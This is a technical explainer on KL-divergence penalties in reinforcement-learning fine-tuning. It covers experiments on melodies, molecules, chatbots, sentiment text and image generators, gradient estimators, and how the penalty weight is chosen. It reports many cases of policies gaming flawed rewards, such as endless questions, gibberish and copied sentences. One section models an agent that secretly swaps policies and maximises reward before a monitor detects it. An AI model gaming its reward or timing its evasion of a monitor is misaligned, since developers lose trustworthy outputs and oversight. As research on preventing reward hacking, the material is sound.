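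Jaques and colleagues collected 192 ratings from crowdworkers, who for each rating heard two melodies and said which they preferred. The workers rated melodies from all three penalised models significantly higher than those from the data-only model. They did not hear melodies from the model trained on the rules alone, so the study shows that reward-only training caused the model to drift from the data, but not that the drift made its music worse.

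The ratings also don't support the entropy term, since listeners liked the Q-learning melodies as much as those from Ψ-learning. Sampling from exp(Q) after training may have supplied enough variety. G-learning stayed closest to the reference model, yet listeners rated its melodies below those of the other two methods. Jaques and colleagues describe them as energetic but chaotic, with sequences of repeated notes. They suggest that the repetition comes from mixing in the probabilities of the reference model directly, because that model strongly favours repeated notes. Staying closer to the reference model can make the result worse when that model has the fault the reward is meant to correct.

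### Molecules and missing rules

In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write molecules in SMILES, a notation in which "CCO" stands for ethanol. Only about a third of the strings it generated described valid molecules. The reward favoured validity, ease of synthesis, a standard drug-likeness score and a high logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. The reward also penalised unrealistically large carbon rings.

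Even with the penalty, the model could exploit the reward in two ways. It could write "N", a single nitrogen atom, over and over, or it could write a long chain of carbon atoms, which has an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues had to add rules against strings shorter than any in the training data and against runs of carbon longer than any there.

With these rules and β = 2.85, the share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8% and mean logP from 2.07 to 4.21. The molecules also became easier to synthesise, but their drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The model had moved towards simple molecules with more carbon, which are more often valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon is also very common under the reference model. A penalty for diverging from the reference model does little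 to prevent an exploit that relies largely on tokens already likely under that model.

Chemists at AstraZeneca tried to do without such extra rules. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that became REINVENT. Their reference model learned from 1.5 million molecules in the ChEMBL database, and 94% of its strings were valid. For each molecule y, a score S(y) between −1 and 1 sets a target for the policy's log-probability:

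log π_ref(y) + σ · S(y).

The target is the tilted distribution with β = 1/σ, apart from the constant that makes probabilities sum to one. Let d(y) be the target minus the policy's own log-probability. Training samples molecules from the policy and reduces the average of d(y)². If the sampled molecules are held fixed while taking the derivative, the average update direction is

2 · E_{y∼π}[ d(y) ∇log π(y) ],

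which is twice the gradient of J_β/β. The squared error looks quite different from the penalised objective, but following it leads uphill on that objective. The missing constant has no effect, because the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own samples is zero.

In their first test, Olivecrona and colleagues trained models to avoid sulphur. A valid molecule without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0, and a molecule with sulphur −1. They compared REINVENT at β = 0.5 with reward-only REINFORCE and with a version of REINFORCE that adds the reference model's log-probability but no entropy. The properties in the lower rows are averages over sulphur-free molecules.

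| | Reference model | REINVENT | Reward only | Reward plus log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Calculated logP | 3.36 | 3.37 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.26 | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.11 |

Reward-only training and REINVENT did about equally well at avoiding sulphur, but reward-only training did it mostly by writing the letter C. Every string of Cs is a valid molecule without sulphur, so it earns the same reward as a plausible sulphur-free drug. REINVENT removed the sulphur and left the other average properties almost unchanged. Its 98% is close to the 99% that the tilted distribution predicts if one ignores invalid strings.

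Adding only the log-probability ruled out the carbon chains, since the reference model gives them little probability. The policy moved to small, simple molecules instead. This would be expected without the entropy term, because a short string contains fewer uncertain choices and so can have a much higher probability than any long one. Olivecrona and colleagues tried to correct this with an entropy bonus, but the model then produced fewer valid strings. This is a little surprising, because the two terms make up the full penalty when weighted equally. The weight or the training rule may have caused the problem.

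Another test by Olivecrona and colleagues shows how the penalty balances reward against likelihood under the reference model. The score measured similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and σ was 15. They first removed celecoxib and its close relatives from the data and retrained the reference model, which then gave celecoxib a log-probability of −19.2. The drug's perfect score of 1 raises its target log-probability to −19.2 + 15 × 1 = −4.2. A variant that lacks one methyl group scores only 0.74, but its log-probability under the reference model is −15.2, so its target is −15.2 + 15 × 0.74 = −4.1. Under the formula, the policy should therefore write the two about equally often, and after training each made up about a third of the output.

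### Molecules revisited in 2025

In *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested several forms of regularisation on 23 molecule-design tasks. They measured the score on each task and how many molecules passed filters against unusual chemistry.

Reward-only REINFORCE did not collapse into carbon chains here. Averaged over the tasks, about 95% of its strings were valid and 62% of its molecules passed the chemical filters. The rewards differed from those Olivecrona and colleagues used, and training was much shorter, with a budget of 10,000 molecules per task compared with their 128,000. A small budget limits how far a policy can drift, even without a penalty.

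Adding a KL term raised the share of molecules that passed the filters by up to 18% and output variety by up to 12%, but slightly lowered the score. A bonus for log-probability under the reference model raised the share by up to 12% but reduced variety by up to 20%. This matches the theory, in which variety comes from the penalty's entropy term. However, Thomas and colleagues used KL(reference‖policy), the reverse of the usual order. That version heavily penalizes giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model, so the usual penalty might protect variety less well.

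The log-probability bonus is still in use despite this weakness. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) adds it to the reward in the form Thomas and colleagues proposed.

### Chatbots that people rated

Users did judge a reward-only model in a later dialogue experiment. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned chatbots on a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots. The new bots held no conversations during training.

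The reward had seven parts with similar weights. Four depended on how the user reacted: positive sentiment, a shift from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". Two rewarded long conversations and replies close in meaning to the user's message. The seventh gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, so a bot could earn the full point regardless of what the user said.

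The reward-only bot fully exploited the seventh part by asking a question in every turn and always using the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised bots wrote more realistic sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

Ninety crowdworkers talked with the bots and rated them on seven-point scales. With ordinary Q-learning, the penalty raised the average rating for quality from 1.87 to 2.38 and for fluency from 2.36 to 3.24. The sum of five ratings rose from 11.9 to 14.0, and with Ψ-learning it reached 14.7. Across all the bots, those with the penalty had significantly higher totals than those without.

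It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from preventing reward hacking. A model that learns from a fixed record can also overestimate the value of replies that are rare in the record, and it never gets to try them out. Penalising divergence from the reference model discourages these replies too. The reward-only bot was no better than the penalised ones at eliciting the user reactions it was trained to maximise, and was clearly worse than the one trained with Ψ-learning. If a flawed reward had been the only problem, one would expect the bot to score higher on that reward and lower on quality, so some of its failure was probably due to poor learning.

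The penalised bots elicited more positive reactions than the reference model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues believe that the reward did not fully cover what makes a good conversation. On this evidence, the penalty limited the damage from optimising an incomplete reward but did not make up for what the reward left out. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), used the same kind of penalty and reported significant improvements over other methods of learning from fixed records, with ratings from 80 users.

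### Positive text without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a setting where the policy could generate new text throughout training, so it was not limited to a fixed record. A small version of the language model GPT-2 continued passages from novels for 24 tokens. As in their comparison with the tilted distribution, the reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews instead of following hand-written rules, but it stayed fixed and its score was known exactly.

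Without the penalty, the policy reached a score of about 8, which means the classifier gave its text a 99.97% probability of being positive, but the text was gibberish. In the published samples, all three prompts led to the same high-scoring continuation, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Ziegler and colleagues then tried an entropy bonus instead of the penalty. The continuations now varied, but they were still meaningless strings of words and phrases such as "instantly", "tightly" and "Love this ride". Unlike the penalty, the bonus did not keep the text coherent or within the range where the classifier's judgment was meaningful.

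A programming error later showed what happens when the penalty works but the reward is wrong. During training on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Because the penalty preserved the model's fluency, the result was, in the words of Ziegler and colleagues, "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

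Milder errors in the reward also affected the policy despite the penalty. People compared continuations from two policies trained with a penalty, one on the review classifier and the other on human judgments of the same task. They preferred the second policy's continuations for 77% of prompts.

On summarisation, the penalised policies trained on 60,000 human comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 98% of the sentences in their summaries of news articles and 71% in their summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more truthful, with 29 out of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 for the model before fine-tuning. But the researchers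 had not wanted this kind of summary, and the penalty was too weak to prevent the copying.

### Recent experiments on images

Image generators give a newer test of the same question, because simple rules can check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for but not whether it looks good. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. One reward used an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. For counting, it was

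r = 1 − |objects in the image − objects requested| / objects requested.

The other test rewarded legible text by comparing the letters in the image with the requested ones. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on the object test and from 59% to 92% on the text test, while separate measures of image quality hardly changed. Without the penalty, the model reached similar scores sooner, but image quality fell.

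Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty does more than slow training down, and that stopping early is not equivalent to using it. With a suitable weight and longer training, the penalised model matched the reward of the unpenalised one and kept its image quality. When the reward was instead a learned model of human preferences, training without the penalty did not reduce image quality, but it made the images much less varied. *AR-GRPO* (2025) likewise credits the penalty with keeping a different type of image generator from settling on a narrow range of high-quality images.

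Some divergence penalties have failed. *UniGRPO* (2026) compares training without a penalty, with the standard KL penalty, and with a penalty on the squared difference between the two models' velocities. The velocity is the direction in which a model moves the noisy image at each step. Without a penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the images took on unnatural, oversaturated textures. The standard penalty held back the training reward considerably, but grid-like artefacts still appeared by step 250. *UniGRPO* recommends the velocity penalty.

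The formula that Liu and colleagues give for the standard penalty suggests a possible reason. With their noise schedule, the KL divergence at each step is proportional to

((1 − t) / t) · ‖v_policy − v_ref‖²,

where v is the velocity and t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. The same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. A policy can therefore change a great deal in the early steps for a small penalty, whereas a plain squared difference counts every step equally. Whether this explains the artefacts depends on how closely the noise schedule in *UniGRPO* resembles theirs.

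*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) argues against the penalty. In its experiments, the KL term lowered both the reward and the visual quality of the images. A large KL weight restricted learning, and a small one did not prevent reward hacking. The paper's alternative, Adv-GRPO, drops the penalty but also changes the reward by training the reward network during fine-tuning to prefer a set of reference images to the policy's own. Examples of good images therefore still influence the policy through the reward, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

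## Computing the penalty and choosing its weight

Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled outputs, because the exact value for text is a sum over more sequences than any computer could list. They then have to turn the estimate into a training signal, and some common methods pull the policy back too weakly, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Choosing the penalty weight β is also difficult. Published values range from 0.0001 to 2.85 and are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

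### One training step

The policy generates an output for a prompt, and the system records the probability that the policy gave each token. The system then runs the prompt and output through the frozen reference model, which assigns its own probability to each of the same tokens. A token's log-ratio is the difference between the logarithms of its two probabilities. The values for a four-token output might look like this.

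| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Whole output | 0.216 | 0.065 | 1.20 |

The token log-ratios add up to 1.20, the log-ratio of the whole output. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's outputs. It is never negative, although the log-ratio of a single output is negative when the reference model assigns that output a higher probability than the policy does.

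Ziegler and colleagues subtract the log-ratio from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

If the output above earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward to 0.88, which reinforcement learning then uses like any other reward. GRPO popularised a different method, which leaves the reward unchanged and adds β times an estimate of the divergence to the loss.

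Both arrangements need the reference model. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a model with seven billion parameters takes 14 GB of memory. The policy needs several times as much, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The additional computation is modest, because the reference model scores all the tokens of a finished output in a single pass, while generating text takes one pass per token. The reference model doesn't change, so the system can reuse its scores when it makes several updates on the same batch. Developers who train only a small set of added weights don't need a second copy, because they can switch those weights off to recover the reference model. Even so, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists lower memory use among the reasons other researchers have given for dropping the penalty.

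### Three estimators

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from samples. Let δ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled output or token. The estimators are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio itself, and k3 adds δ − 1 to it. Over samples from the policy, δ averages Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 has the same mean as k1. k3 is also never negative, because log δ is never more than δ − 1. k2 is never negative either, but its mean is close to the divergence only when the two models are similar.

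Suppose the output is a single token, heads or tails, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows each estimator's mean and standard deviation across samples.

| Policy (heads, tails) | True divergence | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

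When the policy is close to the reference model, k1 is very noisy. Its standard deviation is about ten times the quantity it estimates, and 36 times that of k3. This is why many developers prefer k3. Further away the advantage disappears, and at (0.9, 0.1) k3 is slightly noisier than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, therefore dispute the claim that k3 is simply the better estimator, and point out that its variance can be infinite when the policy almost never produces something the reference model often does. (This is a different group from the one behind *Flow-GRPO*.)

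### How a good estimate gives a wrong gradient

Liu and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that training doesn't use the value of the penalty at all. It uses the gradient, the direction in which the penalty changes as the network's weights change. The correct gradient of the divergence is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) · ∇log π(y) ].

Changing the policy's weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output occurs. If an estimator is in the loss, differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed, so it captures only the change in the estimator's value on those outputs. If the estimator is in the reward, training treats its value as fixed and adjusts only how often each output occurs. Shah and colleagues show that the two parts together give the correct gradient for either k1 or k3. Most systems use only one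 part, and whether that gives the correct gradient depends on the estimator.

The differences are easy to calculate for the coin. The policy has one parameter, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of heads, and it starts at p = 0.9. If the gradient is positive, reducing the penalty lowers p, which moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Implementation | Average gradient |
|---|---|
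| Exact divergence | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 |

k1 in the reward is the traditional method and gives the correct gradient. k2 in the loss gives the same one, because the derivative of half a square is the log-ratio times the derivative of log π. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence and recommend both, although k2 is the only one of the three estimators with the wrong mean.

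Putting k1 in the loss only adds noise to the gradient, because the term's gradient is zero on average. The reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so its derivative is zero. That leaves ∇log π, which averages to zero over samples from the policy because probabilities sum to one.

k3 in the reward is worse, since it pushes the policy away from the reference model. At (0.9, 0.1) the policy produces too few tails. k1 gives tails a penalty of −1.61, which is a bonus, and so encourages the policy to produce more of them. k3 is never negative, so it can't give a bonus. It penalises heads by 0.14 and tails by 2.39, and the policy learns to produce even fewer tails.

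### Where k3 in the loss goes wrong

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues compare the number by which k3 multiplies ∇log π with the correct multiplier. The correct multiplier is −log δ, where δ is the reference model's probability for the output divided by the policy's. k3 gives 1 − δ, which is close to the correct value only when δ is near 1. If the policy makes an output 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct multiplier is 4.6 and k3 gives 0.99. k3's multiplier never exceeds 1, however much more likely the output becomes. If the policy makes an output 100 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3 gives −99, so one rare sample can cause a very large update.

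Shah and colleagues identify that this method instead minimises the reversed divergence, KL(reference‖policy), whose gradient it matches on average at each token. In the coin example, 0.400 is exactly the gradient of the reversed divergence. The reversed divergence does much less than the usual one to discourage adding tokens that the reference model rarely uses.

This makes a large difference when the reward has a flaw. In the earlier example with four possible outputs, the exploit D is worthless but scores 5. If each output is a single token, the best policy under the usual penalty at β = 1 produces D 3.6% of the time. Under the reversed penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability of β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 it produces D 73% of the time, and true quality is 0.35 instead of 1.48. The reversed penalty stays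 small as long as the policy still produces the other outputs fairly often. A developer who copies a weight from a system with k1 in the reward to one with k3 in the loss may therefore get far less protection.

Implementations that put the estimator in the loss often also fail to correct for outdated samples. PPO usually makes several updates on one batch of outputs, so after the first update the outputs come from a slightly older policy. The usual correction multiplies each term by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. A penalty inside the reward receives this correction automatically, but Liu and colleagues report that developers commonly leave it out when the penalty is a separate loss term.

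The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss also requires treating the whole response as a single action. Systems normally compute the estimators token by token. The derivative of k2 then accounts only for each token's own log-ratio, while the correct gradient also includes the token's effect on the log-ratios of later tokens. The k2 derivative can therefore miss the effect of a word that is unremarkable in itself but leads the policy into unusual text.

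### What the two papers measured

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the exact gradient. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had low bias.

They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tried each combination of estimator and position at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and always updated the models on fresh outputs.

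| Implementation | Training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some weights for Qwen and at all but one for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Complete or partial collapse at every weight |

They compared the two stable methods on two sets of math problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better on both math and science. Its accuracy was on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on math and 19.1% higher on science for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% higher for Llama. In a shorter run at β = 0.1, k3 also did better in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, than in the loss alone.

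These results support the theory, but using the same β doesn't make two differently computed penalties equally strong. Accuracy fell as β rose with both methods, so whichever one restrains the policy less at a given β has an advantage for that reason alone. Comparing them at equal divergence would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of how it is computed. The results also don't show that a penalty was useful. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without any penalty worked best.

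The penalty helped when the training data was out of date. Large training systems often generate text and update the policy at the same time. This saves time, but the text then comes from an earlier version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, although neither has an exactly correct gradient in this setting.

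Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about 7,300 math prompts and β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty, as the theory predicts. The noise from the useless term did no visible harm, though it did in Shah and colleagues' runs. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with k3, and its rewards and response lengths varied less. Both k2 and k3 lowered the reward compared with using no penalty.

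The two papers' entropy results conflict. Liu and colleagues measured slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3 when both were in the loss. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, even though k1 in the reward should behave like k2 in the loss. The papers used different models and penalty weights, and may also have handled individual tokens differently. Shah and colleagues say that the entropy and divergence they measured do not explain why k1 in the reward performed better.

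### The weight depends on the scale of the reward

The best policy depends only on the ratio r/β, so a weight is meaningful only together with the reward it was used with. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's outputs, but other researchers use rewards with very different ranges. The smallest weight in the table below comes from *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, in which Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs.

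| Experiment | Task | β or target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Melodies | 0.5 | Rule scores, with penalties up to 100 |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Molecules | 2.85 | Sum of rule scores |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | News summaries | 0.1 | Reward model, variance 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Reward model, variance 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Descriptive style | Target of 6 nats | Reward model, variance 1 |
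| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Positive style | Target of 10 nats | Reward model, variance 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Math | 0.05 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Number puzzles, outdated samples | 0.005 | Checkable reward |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Math | 0.5 | Accuracy and format, rescaled within each group |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Dialogue | 0.01 | Reward model |
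| Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Programs | 0.0001 | −1 to 1 |

Training methods also rescale rewards. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO systems typically subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalise the result, so both are rescaled together. GRPO divides only the reward by its standard deviation σ within the group of responses to one prompt, and adds the penalty separately. In effect, it maximises r/σ − β·KL, which has the same best policy as r − βσ·KL, so the effective weight of the penalty is βσ.

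The same β balances the reward and the penalty differently across prompts and over the course of a run. For a pass/fail reward with success rate s, the standard deviation is √(s(1−s)), so the effective weight is 0.5β for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 0.1β for one it solves 1% of the time. The weight falls back to about 0.1β when the success rate reaches 99%. If all the responses in a group pass or all fail, the reward has no effect and only the penalty moves the policy.

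The appropriate β also depends on response length. Suppose the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The total divergence is 0.24 nats over the 24 tokens of the style tasks, but 40 nats over a 4,000-token solution to a math problem. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.024 for the short text and 4 for the long one, which is four times the maximum reward from a pass/fail test. Long reasoning tasks therefore tend to need a smaller β, even if the rewards have the same range.

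### Adjusting the weight during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. After each measurement, the controller computes the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target,

limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e.

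With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller limits this to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2. At 6.3 nats the error is 0.05, so β grows by only 0.5%. When the divergence is below the target, β falls by at most 2% per update. The style experiments used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, so a controller that acts once per batch can change β by a large factor during a run.

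In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for the style tasks but fixed weights for the summaries. The later experiments in the table also use fixed weights. The controller's drawbacks may help explain this. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* that someone still has to choose the target divergence and the rule for updating β. A target in nats is also no easier to carry over to another task than β is, because the divergence grows with output length.

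A target can also be too high for the task. For a pass/fail reward that the reference model earns 10% of the time, perfect success requires no more than 2.3 nats of divergence from that model. With a target of 6 nats, the controller would keep lowering β even after the policy already succeeded every time. The penalty would fade, and the policy could drift further from the reference model with no gain in reward. A fixed, positive β would keep pulling the policy back.

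### Choosing the weight by detectability

Harris and colleagues propose deriving the penalty weight β from the reward and the reference model. They imagine an agent that has secretly replaced the reference model with a fine-tuned policy and collects reward until a monitor watching the outputs notices the switch.

The monitor's best method is to multiply together the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y) of the outputs it sees, and to raise the alarm when the product exceeds 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. Each output adds, on average, KL(π‖π_ref) to the logarithm of the product. Detection therefore takes about log(1/α)/KL outputs. At α = 5%, a policy with a divergence of 0.1 nats lasts for about 30 outputs. The agent's total reward is the reward per output times this number, so the agent should maximise

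E[r] / KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy that achieves the highest reward per nat of divergence is a tilted distribution, and its weight, β\*, equals that reward per nat. Harris and colleagues find β\* by bisection. At each step, they compute the best value of the penalised objective for a trial β. If the value is positive, some policy achieves more than β per nat, so β\* is higher than the trial β; if negative, it is lower. Each step halves the interval containing β\*, so narrowing it from a width of 1 to 0.01 takes seven steps, and each step requires a complete fine-tuning run.

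The method needs the reference model's average reward to be negative. Otherwise the agent could stay arbitrarily close to the reference model without risking detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's average reward and a further margin ρ, which they set by hand, from all rewards.

The margin ρ largely determines the result. At β\*, the gain in reward exceeds β·KL by ρ. The formulas for the tilted distribution show that β·KL is half the gain as long as the variance of the reward stays about constant, so the chosen policy gains about 2ρ, whatever the task. In the example with four outputs, a margin of 0.1 gives a β\* of about 1.9, at which the exploit is rare and true quality is 1.38. A margin of 0.5 gives a β\* of about 0.57, at which the exploit makes up 32% of the output. The calculation uses only the proxy reward, so we can't use it to tell which margin is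 safe.

Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B to continue the phrase "Once upon a time". The reward was the story's length in characters, and another language model judged whether the stories were coherent. The method chose policies near the bend of the trade-off curve, where stories were longer but coherence had not yet fallen sharply. For Qwen, trying the same number of weights on a fixed grid gave policies closer to one extreme or the other. For Llama, the grid also found some policies near the bend, but a person would have had to pick them out. Harris and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the test was narrow, with only one prompt and a length reward.

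They also tested the monitor, which had trained its own copy of the policy and did not know the agent's. It caught the Qwen policy after an average of 1.08 outputs, so the policy with the best reward per unit of detectability can be very easy to detect. It caught the Llama policies after about four to seven outputs.

### A reference that follows the policy

Another approach keeps the constraint but lets the reference change. Ma and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model restricts the policy even when its outputs are good. They instead use the reference model as an editor, which takes the question and the policy's answer and returns a version with as few corrections as possible. In the programming task, the editor also receives the reward. If the new version earns a higher reward, the policy is trained to imitate it, and otherwise no constraint applies.

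Ma and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming. With the usual penalty, the policy stayed near the reference model and the reward levelled off. Without a penalty, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the editor, the reward and the divergence both kept rising. The collapse was partly due to the experimental design, because the team deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the usual penalty at its default weight began to fail. They then tuned that weight until training was stable again.

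In a second programming test, Ma and colleagues added the editor to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.2% before fine-tuning, 29.3% with DAPO alone and 33.0% with the editor added. The editor increased training time by 48%, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. DAPO normally has no divergence penalty, but the settings listed for the DAPO baseline include a KL weight of 0.01, so it is unclear whether that baseline was trained with a penalty.

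The editor also depends entirely on the reward to identify bad answers, so it can repair broken code and incoherent text but can't protect against exploits that the reward doesn't detect. In the programming task, it is told to copy any answer with full marks unchanged. A program that passes the tests by a trick would receive full marks, and even if the editor removed the trick, the system would discard the correction for not scoring higher. The usual penalty lowers the total score of such a program if the reference model would rarely write it.

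A simpler method is to periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, does this and measures the divergence with k2 in the loss. Liu and colleagues credit the resets with removing the drop in performance that the penalty caused, and cite ProRL as evidence that the penalty still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable. Shah and colleagues also mention earlier work in which regular resets closed the gap between training with and without a penalty on outdated samples.

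Each reset weakens the penalty for moving away from the original reference model. Suppose training reaches the best policy for a given β before each reset. After one round, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_ref·exp(2r/β). After n rounds, the policy is the same as the best policy for the original reference model with a penalty weight of β/n. If the rounds are too short to reach the best policy, the penalty still weakens, but more slowly.

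In the example with four outputs and β = 1, the exploit's share rises from 3.6% after one round to 99.8% after four, although the measured divergence from the latest reference model never looks alarming. If the reward is instead a reliable pass/fail test and the original model succeeds 10% of the time, the same four rounds raise the success rate to 86%.

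## Whether the penalty protects true quality: measurements

When developers train a policy against a learned reward model, true quality typically rises, then falls. In the most direct test of whether the penalty helps, from 2022, a penalised policy was no better than an unpenalised one at the same distance from the reference model, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Later experiments with newer models showed the same rise and fall but did not retest the penalty.

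### A reward model in place of people

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know true quality at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

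In this design the gold score is true quality by definition. The design leaves out the difference between the gold model's scores and what people actually want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

They optimised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the network unchanged: the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy has an exact formula. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given response, and assume there are no ties. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n may be the best and the other n − 1 must score lower. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1)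 log u, and log u averages −1/n over best-of-n samples, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

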